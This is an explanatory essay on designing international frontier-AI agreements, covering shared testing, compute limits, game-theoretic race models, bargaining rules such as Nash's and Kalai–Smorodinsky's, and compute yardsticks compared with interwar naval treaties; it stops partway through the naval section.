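# Designing agreements on frontier AI when the parties' benefits are hard to compare

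## What these agreements are and why their benefits are hard to compare

In agreements on frontier AI, governments or companies promise one another to test, limit or make safer the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few agreements are in force, mostly voluntary ones, and many more are proposals. The parties are the governments and developers that negotiate an agreement or are bound by it, and they start from different positions. The United States leads in frontier models and advanced chips, and China follows. Many other governments, including India's, care mainly about who gets access to frontier models and on what terms. A handful of large developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train frontier models, while smaller companies train weaker models or build products on the large developers' work.

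### Three kinds of promise

Shared testing means that parties evaluate models together, open them to outside evaluation, or exchange test methods and results. In June 2026, for example, President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Washington and Beijing, despite their rivalry, were also looking for ways to share tests of advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), whose title uses "SI" (super intelligence), the Trump administration's name for AI.

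A compute limit caps the total computation used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge that would prohibit training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Crossing most thresholds in law and treaty proposals brings oversight rather than a ban. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the international proposals that the paper reviews start oversight at thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

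Safety commitments are promises to take a precaution or to hold back. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September 2026 that his company would slow its development of AI (Bharath Reddy, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, The Indian Express, 2026).

The table lists what each party could plausibly gain from each kind of promise. These gains are inferred from the parties' positions and have not been measured.

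| Party | Shared testing | Compute limit | Safety commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ahead | Early warning of dangerous capabilities | Lower risk of catastrophe; a preserved lead, if the limit also binds the rival | Lower risk without new law |
| Government behind | Information about the leader's models and methods | Time to catch up, if the limit binds mainly the leader | Lower risk from models built abroad |
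| Large developer | Easier access to markets that demand tests | Relief from the cost of racing | Reputation; room for caution if competitors promise the same |
| Small developer | Test methods it could not afford to develop | Time to catch up while its own models stay below the limit | Reputation with customers and regulators |

Some of these gains are in direct conflict. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A limit cannot both protect this lead and give China time to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives an illustrative scenario in which the follower is six months behind and draws 81 percent of its initial progress from knowledge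 that spreads from the leader. If only the leader halts, that source dries up as the gap closes, and the follower needs 12 months to draw level. If both halt, the gap remains, so whom a limit binds matters as much as the level at which it is set.

### Four difficulties

The parties' gains come in different units. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report on checking compliance, describes a scenario in which a US company builds a system that can automate almost all remote work, China threatens war if development continues, and the two governments settle on an arrangement that mostly monitors the United States. The United States avoids a war. China gains assurance that American progress is slow, and possibly the previous generation of models or a payment out of US growth. Each government can decide how much of one benefit it would trade for another.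 For example, it might give up one month of its lead, but not two, to cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The other government would trade at a different rate, and there is no market to set a common one.

Even when the gain is measured in a single unit, its size is uncertain, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that an agreement prevented. If ten years pass after a deal without a catastrophe, a party that feared one will credit the deal, a party that did not will see needless restraint, and the ten years alone cannot show which is right. Estimates made in advance also vary widely. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint on whether a moratorium could serve states' own interests, assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They cite survey data in which, depending on the question, between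 38 and 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of such an outcome. Gan's main scenario, taken from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the risk at 75 percent for unrestrained development and about 40 percent under strict safety rules, a cut of about 35 points. The same proportional cut to a 15 percent risk removes about 7 points, so two parties who disagree only about whether the starting risk is 75 or 15 percent would differ fivefold on what the rules are worth.

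Each party also knows its own valuation better than anyone else does, and has reason to misstate it. A government that wants a pause can feign indifference and ask for concessions in return for agreeing to one. A small developer may win an exemption by overstating the cost of testing. Public statements are therefore weak evidence of what a party values. Asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, since China might not pause too (quoted in Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). A government that dreads catastrophe and distrusts its rival would give that answer, but so would one that cares little about the risk and wants concessions for restraint. Formal models mostly omit this problem. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham,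 Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives both countries the same information and the same view of benefits and risks, and Roussel and his co-authors leave differing beliefs to future work.

The last difficulty would remain even if every party told the truth and every risk were known. Economists represent a party's preferences by numbers, called utilities, that reproduce its choices, including its choices between gambles. Suppose a deal raises one government's utility from 0 to 6 and another's from 0 to 3. Multiplying all of the second government's utilities by ten would make its gain 30 while describing exactly the same choices. Neither government's behaviour can settle which multiplier is right, so these numbers can't be used to tell which government gains more. Roussel and colleagues set the value of a safe victory at 1 for both states, which simplifies the algebra but isn't evidence that both would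 value it equally.

People often compare benefits between individuals, and rightly so. Bread does more for a starving man than for a full one, and some philosophers think there are facts about such comparisons. Such facts are harder to believe in for governments and companies, whose "gain" already combines the interests of ministries, shareholders, voters and factions. Measuring benefits by what each party would pay doesn't solve the problem, because a rich government will pay more than a poor one for the same relief. The parties can still adopt a standard for comparing benefits, such as lives saved or dollars offered, but they would then be agreeing on a norm rather than discovering whose gain is larger.

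### Fair shares and the no-deal outcome

These difficulties would matter less if parties only wanted to be better off, but they also ask for reciprocity and a fair share, which both seem to require a comparison. Reciprocity is simple if it means that each side makes the same promise, but identical promises can impose very different burdens. In the monitoring scenario above, the United States holds about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, so a common cap on training would stop US projects that China could not have attempted even without the cap. A negotiator who wants equal burdens, or an equal division of the gains, has to say how large each side's burden or gain is, and so faces all four difficulties. Some bargaining rules do not need a common unit, and parties can also compare what each contributes (chips, FLOP, days of access) instead of what each gains.

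Each party can check whether a deal is worth signing without comparing its benefits with anyone else's. It compares the deal with its no-deal outcome, which is what it expects to happen if the parties reach no agreement. Party *i* has reason to sign only if *u*ᵢ(deal) > *u*ᵢ(no deal), where *u*ᵢ is that party's own scale. Multiplying the scale by ten doesn't change which side is larger. Misstatement isn't a problem either, because a party has no reason to deceive itself. Uncertainty remains, but each party can use its own estimate without persuading anyone else of it.

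The no-deal outcome includes whatever the other parties will do next, such as training stronger models or tightening chip controls, so it is not the same as the present situation. Threats can also change it. In the monitoring scenario, Washington accepts inspections it would otherwise refuse because having no deal could lead to war. A deal can therefore pass the check without being fair. Usually many deals pass, so the check also doesn't determine which one to choose.

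Gan's condition for a pause between two leading powers has the same form. The pause can be sustained if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating, so each government compares its own costs with its own gains.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

A deal that leaves every party better off than no deal can still collapse, because a party may gain even more by signing and then breaking its promise. Whether a party would gain from breaking its promise depends on the game the parties are in.

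Abraham, Kavner and Moon, writing for the research organisation RAND, model two countries that seek artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each country either restrains itself or races. The first to succeed receives *A*, the other receives *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first; if one restrains itself alone, its chance falls to *x*. If anybody races, both countries bear a shared cost *c* for the added danger. As an example, take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25. With a low danger, *c* = 1, the formulas give these payoffs, the row country's first:

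| Prisoner's dilemma (*c* = 1) | Other restrains itself | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Race** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Racing pays whatever the other does: 7 beats 6, and 5 beats 3. Both therefore race and end up with 5 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma. With a higher danger, *c* = 3, the same formulas give a different game:

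| Assurance game (*c* = 3) | Other restrains itself | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Race** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Each party now does better by restraining itself if the other does (6 against 5), but still does better by racing if the other races (3 against 1). This is the assurance game, also called a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game, in which each party restrains itself if it trusts the other to do so.

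The switch between the two games depends on whether a country gains more than it loses by racing against a restrained rival. Racing raises its chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), here 2, but also brings the loss *c* on itself. Cheating therefore benefits the country only if *c* is below 2. If the rival is already racing, both countries suffer the loss anyway, so joining in adds no further loss, and mutual racing remains stable in both games. None of this requires comparing one country's payoffs with the other's, because only the order of each country's own payoffs matters.

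Mutual restraint beats the no-deal outcome in both tables, so the check described above does not distinguish the two games, but they call for different agreements. In the dilemma, a country would race even if it were certain that the other would restrain itself, so trust does not help and the agreement has to change the payoffs. A certain penalty of slightly more than 1 for racing would turn the first table into an assurance game, and a penalty of more than 2 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. The assurance game requires no penalty, but each country needs confidence that the other will restrain itself. With the payoffs in the second table, restraint is the better choice only if a country thinks the chance of the other's restraint is above two-thirds. Inspections and open information can provide that confidence.

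Mistaking a stag hunt (also called an assurance game) for a prisoner's dilemma is less serious than the reverse. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), a paper on cooperation among AI companies, points out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt. Parties who prepare for a prisoner's dilemma but are in a stag hunt have set up enforcement they did not need, or perhaps have given up a deal they could have reached. If they rely on trust in a real prisoner's dilemma, they lose the agreement.

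Researchers disagree about which game describes the AI race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that it is a trust dilemma, because a technology powerful enough to be worth racing for would also make war and loss of control more likely. They concede that a state may still build out of fear that its rival will. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building to below 10 percent would reverse that choice.

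*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, locates the boundary with a simpler model, in which nothing happens if neither side builds. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the harm of catastrophe and *q* the chance that the winner loses control. Building while the rival holds back is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the boundary is a 10 percent chance of losing control. The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on *q* and *D*, which the parties disagree about most and no observation has settled.

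The parties may also be in different positions. Roussel and colleagues model a race in which one state leads, and find cases where the leader pauses while the laggard races on. With a clear lead (0.2 on their scale), low technological uncertainty (0.1) and a winner who takes everything, their published formulas imply that the leader pauses whatever its rival does once it considers loss of control about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard won't match a pause until its own ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader is willing to pause but the laggard isn't, even if both see the danger alike. For pairs as unequal as the United States and China, a model with a leader and a laggard is more informative than a symmetric payoff table.

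The kind of promise may also matter. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. This classification is plausible, though it is not a finding about real governments. Secretly exceeding a compute limit could win a race, whereas secretly skipping a safety test gains a developer little if the test protects its own product. If so, two parties could need penalties to enforce their compute limit but only good information to sustain their shared testing.

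## Rules for choosing a deal when benefits share no unit

After each party compares the deals on offer with its no-deal outcome, there are usually several deals that everyone would sign. Bargaining theory has produced rules for choosing among them, which differ in how much the parties have to know about one another's benefits.

### Four rules

Party *i*'s gain from a deal is *g*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ, where *u*ᵢ is what the party gets from the deal and *d*ᵢ is its no-deal outcome, both measured on the party's own scale.

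*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) proposes choosing the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains. This rule follows from four properties that Nash thought a reasonable choice should have. The chosen deal is efficient, meaning that no other deal would make one party better off without making another worse off. The choice also stays the same if someone swaps the parties' names, changes the unit or zero point of one party's benefits, or removes a deal that was not chosen. Economists call the last property the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

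In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced the last of these properties and derived a different rule for two parties. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of *m*ᵢ, the most that party could gain from any deal on the list. A party with a larger *m*ᵢ therefore has a claim to more, even if nobody chooses the deal that would have given it the most.

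The egalitarian rule gives all parties equal gains, as large as possible. The utilitarian rule picks the deal with the largest sum of gains. If no deal on the list gives exactly equal gains or shares, the usual substitute is the deal whose smallest gain or share is largest.

| Rule | Formula to maximise | What the parties need to know | Unaffected by one party's unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | *g*₁ × *g*₂ × … × *g*ₙ | Each party's gains on its own scale | Yes |
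| Kalai–Smorodinsky | smallest *g*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ | The same, including each party's best attainable gain | Yes |
| Egalitarian | smallest *g*ᵢ | Gains in a common unit | No |
| Utilitarian | *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ | Utilities in a common unit, but no no-deal outcome | No |

The last column follows from what happens when one party's scale is multiplied by ten. The product for every deal is also multiplied by ten, so the order of the deals stays the same. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule the ten cancels, because it appears in both *g*ᵢ and *m*ᵢ. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) sets out the properties of all four rules and notes that people usually justify this indifference to units by assuming that utility can't be compared between persons. Using the utilitarian sum requires assuming that it can.

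### Three deals and three parties

Suppose three governments consider three deals, A, B and C. The numbers are invented, and every no-deal outcome is 0.

| Deal | Gains of parties 1, 2, 3 | Sum | Product | Smallest gain | Smallest share of best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 2, 2 | 13 | 36 | 2 | 0.40 |
| B | 4, 4, 3 | 11 | 48 | 3 | 0.44 |
| C | 2, 5, 4 | 11 | 40 | 2 | 0.22 |

Party 1 gains 9 from A and 4 from B, which means it would be indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 4/9 chance of A and a 5/9 chance of no deal.

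The utilitarian rule picks A, and the other three rules pick B. If we change the units so that party 2's numbers are multiplied by 10 and party 3's are halved, the gains become (9, 20, 1) for A, (4, 40, 1.5) for B and (2, 50, 2) for C. The parties' preferences have not changed, but the utilitarian and egalitarian rules now pick C. Nash's rule still picks B, because the products are 180, 240 and 200. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also still picks B, because the shares have not changed.

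If party 1's no-deal outcome rises by 2 in the original units, perhaps because the party has found a cheap way to protect itself from foreign models, its gains from A, B and C fall to 7, 2 and 0. The products are now 28 for A, 24 for B and 0 for C, and the smallest shares are 0.40, 0.29 and 0, so Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both switch to A. The egalitarian rule now ties A and B. The utilitarian rule stays with A because it doesn't use no-deal outcomes, which is also why it can pick a deal that some party would refuse to sign.

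Party 1 can get deal A, which is worth 9 to it instead of 4, with a rise of less than 2 in its no-deal outcome. The product favours A once the rise exceeds 1.5, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule switches to A after a rise of only two-thirds. Party 1 can also get A by worsening party 2's no-deal outcome. The product favours A if that outcome falls by more than 2, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does so if it falls by more than 0.4.

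So the two rules that need no common unit shift the dispute from whose benefit counts for more to what would happen without a deal. This is some progress, because evidence about chip supplies, training plans and export controls bears on the second question, whereas no evidence bears on the right rate for converting one government's utility into another's. But a party can still pretend that it would do well without a deal.

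A party can also manipulate a unit-free rule by lying about its relative gains. If party 1 claims that A is worth more than 12 to it, rather than 9, Nash's rule selects A. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a party can also benefit from proposing deals that nobody would accept. Adding a deal D with gains of (18, 0.5, 0.5) doubles party 1's best attainable gain, so B now gives party 1 only 0.22 of that maximum, and the rule selects A instead of B. Adding D doesn't change the choice under Nash's rule, because the product of D's gains is only 4.5.

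Nash's rule also has a weakness, which is that it gives a side more when that side counts as more parties. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a paper on how agents with different values could settle on a compromise without communicating, Treutlein (2023) considers three players dividing one unit of surplus, two of whom want exactly the same thing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives half to the pair and half to the third player, while Nash's rule gives the pair two-thirds. Treutlein counts this in favour of Nash's rule, because two players ought to get more than one player does. In a treaty, it would encourage governments to bring allies, because a bloc of ten like-minded governments facing a single opponent would get ten-elevenths of the surplus, while one government with the same interests would get half.

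The theory also assumes a convex set of deals, meaning that any mixture of two available deals is also available, for instance by lottery. Without convexity, two quite different deals can tie for the largest product. B wins only because the list of A, B and C isn't convex. A lottery that gives A with a probability of one-third and C with two-thirds has expected gains of 4.33, 4 and 3.33, so no party does worse than under B and two do better. If lotteries were allowed, Nash's rule would select one that gives A with a probability of about 41 percent and C otherwise, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would raise the probability of A to about 56 percent. Governments are unlikely to settle a treaty by lottery, but intermediate terms can serve a similar purpose, such as a compute limit between two proposed limits, or the terms of A for the first year and those of C afterwards. Negotiators should therefore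 check whether anyone can add a better deal to the list before they apply any rule.

### Arrow, Sen and partial comparability

Working only from each party's ranking of the deals, without utilities, fails in general. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three modest conditions. First, if everybody prefers *x* to *y*, the collective ranking puts *x* above *y*. Second, the collective order of *x* and *y* depends only on how individuals order those two. Third, no individual dictates the result.

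Amartya Sen extended the result in 1970, showing that replacing rankings with utilities doesn't help as long as each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. In the example above, Party 1's scale puts A at 9 and B at 4. Multiplying the scale by 0.02 and adding 8.82 leaves A at 9 but moves B to 8.9. Both scales describe the same preferences, so when one looks at A and B alone, the size of the gap means nothing and only the order is left, which Arrow had already shown to be insufficient.

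Nash's rule avoids the problem because it uses a third point, the no-deal outcome. Measured from that point, party 1's gain from A is 2.25 times its gain from B, whatever unit and zero it uses. The ratio is 0.5 for party 2 and 0.67 for party 3. The product of the three ratios is 0.75, which is below 1, so the rule ranks B above A without comparing one party's gain with another's. But it violates Arrow's second condition, because the order of A and B now depends on the no-deal outcome as well as on A and B. It still satisfies Nash's own independence condition, which concerns removing deals from the list while the no-deal outcome stays fixed. This dependence on the no-deal outcome is also the mathematical reason that outcome has so much influence over the choice.

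Sen proposed partial comparability, a middle course between full comparison and none. The parties agree on a range of rates for converting each other's gains, rather than a single rate, and rank one deal above another if it has the larger sum at every rate in the range. Measured in party 1's units, one unit of party 2's gain is worth *w*₂ and one unit of party 3's is worth *w*₃. Deal A has a larger sum than B whenever 2*w*₂ + *w*₃ < 5, and a larger sum than C whenever 3*w*₂ + 2*w*₃ < 7. If everybody accepts that both rates lie between 0.8 and 1.3, A ranks first, but the order of B and C is undetermined. If they can only agree on a range from 0.5 to 2, the method doesn't rank any of the three deals.

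Partial comparability suits negotiators who can dismiss extreme claims ("your month of delay isn't worth a hundred of ours") without settling on an exact figure. It doesn't guarantee that they will accept the result. Parties 2 and 3 may agree on the range and see that deal A has the largest sum, but still refuse it because it gives most of the benefit to party 1.

One simple method is to rescale every party's benefits to a standard size and then add them. The adjusted winner procedure for dividing packages of issues does this by giving each side 100 points. Another version gives every party's utilities the same variance across the possible outcomes. Treutlein shows that this version can violate the most basic requirement of a deal, that no party does worse than it would without one. In his example, two players each choose between two actions, and the four combinations give them (0, 0), (−3,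 −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). Without a compromise they end up at (0, 0). Both players' utilities already have the same variance, so the method picks the outcome with the largest sum, (−1, 3), and player 1 gets −1 instead of 0.

### Two methods that ask for less

In *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) propose a way to reach a compromise without asking the parties for utilities. Like Arrow and Sen, they observe that preferences alone can't settle a compromise between two parties, so they place both parties on a shared probability scale. They fix a measure of size on the set of all possible policies, then score each policy for each party by the fraction of policies that the party likes no better. For either party, a score of 0.9 means that the policy is at least as good as 90 percent of the possible policies. The compromise is the policy for which the lower of the two parties'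 scores is as high as possible.

The method also includes a procedure, the multimatum, for reaching this compromise without a referee who knows what the parties want. The first party offers a set of policies. The second party either picks one, which becomes the deal, or replies with its own set, which must be at least as large. The first party must then choose a policy from that set.

Suppose two governments negotiate over a compute limit on a scale from 0 (strictest) to 1 (loosest), and the first wants 0 and the second 1. If the first government offers a set of size *m*, the second can refuse and reply with everything from 1 − *m* upwards, from which the first would pick 1 − *m*. The second can also accept the offer and take its highest point, which must be at least *m*. The outcome is therefore at least the larger of *m* and 1 − *m*, so the first government does best by offering the lower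 half of the scale, from which the second picks the midpoint. Echenique and Núñez prove that, under fairly general conditions, rational play at every stage leads only to the compromise.

The compromise depends on how size is measured. If the two governments negotiate over limits between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP and measure size in powers of ten, the midpoint is 10²⁵. If they measure it in FLOP, the midpoint is about 5 × 10²⁶, fifty times higher. Echenique and Núñez prove that the choice of measure can make any efficient policy the compromise, unless that policy is already one party's ideal. For a treaty with inspections, exemptions and dates as well as a limit, no measure is obviously the natural one. The procedure also assumes exactly two parties who know each other's preferences. It gives neither party a right to walk away, so the compromise may be worse for a government than no deal. Echenique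 and Núñez leave a version with an outside option to future work.

Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, allow any number of parties and ask each of them for two things: its ideal deal, and the direction in which it would most like to change the current draft. A mediator then revises the draft repeatedly. If *x* is the draft, *x*ᵢ\* party *i*'s ideal and *o*ᵢ an arrow of length 1 in party *i*'s preferred direction, the next draft is

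*x* + *α* × Σ ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ\*‖ *o*ᵢ,

where *α* is the size of the step. Every party pulls in its own direction, and pulls harder the further the draft is from its ideal. The distances are essential. With two parties who want opposite things, bare arrows would cancel at once and the draft would stay wherever it happened to begin.

Gupta and colleagues prove that no method based only on the directions in which parties want to move a proposed deal can always find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky deal. In their example, two parties choose a point *x* between 0 and 1. The first party's cost is *x*², the second's is (*x* − 1)², and each has a cost of 1 if there is no deal. Both rules choose 0.5. If the first party's cost is instead *x*⁴, it still wants to move towards 0 from every point, so the mediator gets the same answers and still chooses 0.5. But Nash's rule now chooses about 0.60, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky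 rule about 0.62.

Gupta and colleagues present this insensitivity as a strength, because a party can't improve its position by exaggerating its losses. In their simulation of ten agents with positions on a plane, distorting the cost functions of half the agents shifted the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions in those agents' favour, while the direction-based result stayed balanced. But a government whose cost function really is *x*⁴ hardly minds small departures from its ideal, and a good compromise would make use of that. The method has no way to distinguish real differences in intensity from pretended ones, so it ignores both.

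It allows another kind of exaggeration. Two parties on a line end up halfway between the ideals they state, so a party whose true ideal is 0.2 can gain by claiming 0. Distance also depends on the scale, as in the multimatum, so the midpoint between two limits changes if they are measured in powers of ten instead of FLOP. The formula leaves out the no-deal outcome, so the parties would have to check afterwards whether all of them would sign. The proof that the drafts converge on an efficient deal requires costs that curve upwards smoothly (strong convexity), which is a demanding assumption about how a government views a treaty.

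The mediator can estimate the directions by asking questions such as "do you prefer this draft to the current one?". Gupta and colleagues simulated portfolio choices by ten investors, allowing between 1 and 10,000 such questions per investor at every step. Accuracy rose with the number of questions and fell with the number of stocks. A cabinet can't answer thousands of questions as software can. A mediator between governments could more realistically circulate a single draft and ask each side which change it wants most, which is close to what mediators do already.

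### When the parties disagree about fairness

All of this assumes that the parties use the same rule. Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using learning agents in small games. In one game, a variant of "Bach or Stravinsky", two players get something only if they choose the same concert. Bach gives them 4 and 1, and Stravinsky gives them 2 each. The utilitarian rule selects Bach, the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky, and Nash's rule selects a fair coin toss between the two, with expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Each choice is defensible, and any of them is better for both players than failing to meet.

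The researchers trained agents separately, as two companies might, and then paired them. They used two games with one obvious form of cooperation, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins, and compared them with two games in which the players could cooperate in several ways that favoured different sides. Under one training method, each agent had a fairness rule, either the sum of the two players' payoffs or that sum with a deduction for inequality. The agent learned to cooperate by its rule and to punish a partner who departed from it.

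In the games with one form of cooperation, separately trained agents mostly cooperated. In the other games, they did somewhat worse than agents trained together if they shared a rule, and much worse if they did not. The clearest figures come from the coin game with unequal benefits, scored on a scale where 0 is complete failure and 1 is the best result by some fairness rule. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 and two inequality-averse agents 0.95. A utilitarian paired with an inequality-averse agent scored 0.12, but 0.92 when they swapped roles. A likely explanation, though the figures alone don't establish it, is that each agent held the rule that favoured itself in the pairing that scored 0.12, and the rule that favoured the other agent in the pairing that scored 0.92. If so, the danger comes from parties adopting the fairness principle that suits them, as one would expect governments to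 do.

The agents in this game also sometimes treated a partner's different idea of fairness as cheating and punished it. Stastny and colleagues therefore built agents that accept several rules and check whether a partner is following one of them before punishing it. Two such agents scored 0.91. But an agent willing to follow either rule ends up following whichever one an inflexible partner insists on, so each side has a reason to be inflexible.

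The experiment shows that cooperation can break down even when every party is willing to be fair and would gain from cooperating. It also shows that a breakdown is less likely when a party announces the principles it would accept, rather than only its favourite. But the experiment doesn't predict how governments will behave. It used two-player games on small grids and payoff tables, the agents knew each other's payoffs exactly, and their designers supplied the list of acceptable rules.

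### Power

A practitioner may object that these rules don't describe real negotiations, where governments get what their power allows. On this view, a state with most of the world's advanced chips won't give up an advantage to satisfy an axiom.

Part of the answer is that the calculation already includes power, which enters Nash's rule through the no-deal outcome. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases where the parties can make threats. Each side first decides what it will do if talks fail, knowing that this will affect the bargain. Treutlein shows that a party can then end up worse off than if everyone had pursued their own interests without an agreement.

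Nash's solution also emerges from a model of haggling in which neither party cares about fairness. In Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers model of 1982, two parties divide a surplus of 1. One proposes a division, the other accepts or makes a counter-offer, and each round of delay multiplies the surplus by a fraction *δ*. Let *v* be the share that a proposer can expect. A party that refuses becomes the proposer one round later, which is worth *δv* to it now, so the current proposer has to offer exactly *δv* and keeps *v* = 1 − *δv*. Solving this gives *v* = 1/(1 + *δ*). The proposer gets 53 percent when *δ* = 0.9 and 50.3 percent when *δ* = 0.99, and as *δ* approaches 1 the division approaches the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains. According to Treutlein's review of the theory, a version in which talks may break down after each refusal approaches the same division.

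A party that can wait longer than another gets more, so the product becomes *g*₁ to the power *α*₁, times *g*₂ to the power *α*₂, and so on, with weights *α* that add up to 1. In the example with A, B and C, equal weights of one-third give B the largest product. If party 1's weight rises above about 0.40 and the others share the rest equally, A has the largest product. Attitudes to risk also matter. Suppose two parties divide 100 units, and one values them in proportion while the other, more cautious, values them by their square root. Nash's rule gives the cautious party only a third. This result holds when the deal's consequences are certain. When they are risky, as those of an AI agreement surely are, a cautious party may do better than a bold one.

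The haggling model therefore supports Nash's rule as a description of bargaining but weakens its claim to be fair, because parties gain by being patient, bold and comfortable without a deal. The model also applies to fewer cases than the axioms do. It assumes that the parties know each other's preferences, which governments don't. When three or more parties must all consent, patient players can sustain many different divisions unless the model restricts their strategies. Some of the parties may also prefer to sign a smaller agreement among themselves, which a model with a single no-deal outcome leaves out. Laboratory studies of human bargaining haven't consistently supported any one rule. Some participants came close to the predictions, and others settled on simple divisions that benefited both sides.

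The other reply to the practitioner is that power rarely determines a single deal. When several deals would meet everyone's minimum, negotiators need a reason to choose one, and a rule that each expects the other to recognise can provide it. Game theorists call the deal selected this way a focal point. Treutlein argues that Nash's solution is a good candidate because it is simple and rests on plausible axioms. As a rough check, he searched the academic literature and found more than ten times as many papers for it as for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, though he concedes that this may be partly because Nash is famous and his solution came first. His argument concerns agents who reach a compromise by reasoning alone, without communicating. Diplomats are more likely to converge on something they can all count, such as the same limit for everyone or the same percentage cut, than on a product of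 utilities that none of them can observe.

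## Matching contributions instead of benefits: compute limits and other yardsticks

Parties who can't agree whose gain is larger can still compare what each of them gives up, using an agreed measure, or yardstick, such as ships, tonnes of carbon dioxide or arithmetic operations. They can check these contributions, which they can't do with benefits. They will still bargain over which yardstick to use, and the one they choose doesn't show that the deal is fair.

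### Caps, cuts, ratios and conversion rates

Suppose that without an agreement, a leader would use 100 units of computing power a year to train models and a follower would use 40.

| Rule | Leader keeps | Follower keeps | Leader gives up | Follower gives up | Leader's compute relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 100 | 40 | – | – | 2.5 |
| Equal cap of 30 | 30 | 30 | 70% | 25% | 1.0 |
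| Equal cut of 50 percent | 50 | 20 | 50% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Fixed ratio of 5 to 3 | 50 | 30 | 50% | 25% | 1.7 |
| Conversion rate, 30 points each | 70 | 30 | 30% | 25%, plus 10 units of new chips | 2.3 |

The equal cap requires the largest cut from the leader. The cap's level matters as much as the fact that it is equal, because a cap of 60 would require no cut from the follower and leave it room to grow. The equal percentage cut preserves the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, even though it sounds even-handed. A fixed ratio can produce any division, so the parties have to negotiate the ratio itself.

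In the last row, each party must contribute 30 points. A unit of training compute counts for one point and a unit of new chips for two, so the follower can meet its share by forgoing 10 units of each. A conversion rate lets each party give up what it values least, but the result depends on the rate. If chips counted for only one point, the follower would have to forgo 20 units of chips instead of 10, in addition to the 10 units of compute.

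The rules also differ in how easily a party can cheat by overstating its starting point. If the leader claims that it would have used 140 units when the true figure is 100, a 50 percent cut leaves it with 70 instead of 50. The points system has the same weakness. A cap or a ratio applies to the compute the parties actually use, so once they have agreed on the numbers, nobody has to establish what each would have used otherwise.

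### Battleships and cruisers

The naval treaties between the world wars used all of these methods except the equal percentage cut. At Washington in 1922, five powers limited the tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allows the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan's limit was three-fifths of the American one, and France's and Italy's were each one-third.

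These totals applied to replacement ships. At first the United States kept 18 ships totaling 500,650 tons and Britain kept 22 totaling 580,450 tons, 16 percent more tonnage. The two fleets would become equal only as new ships replaced old ones, so the parties could agree on equality without first settling how much an old British battleship was worth.

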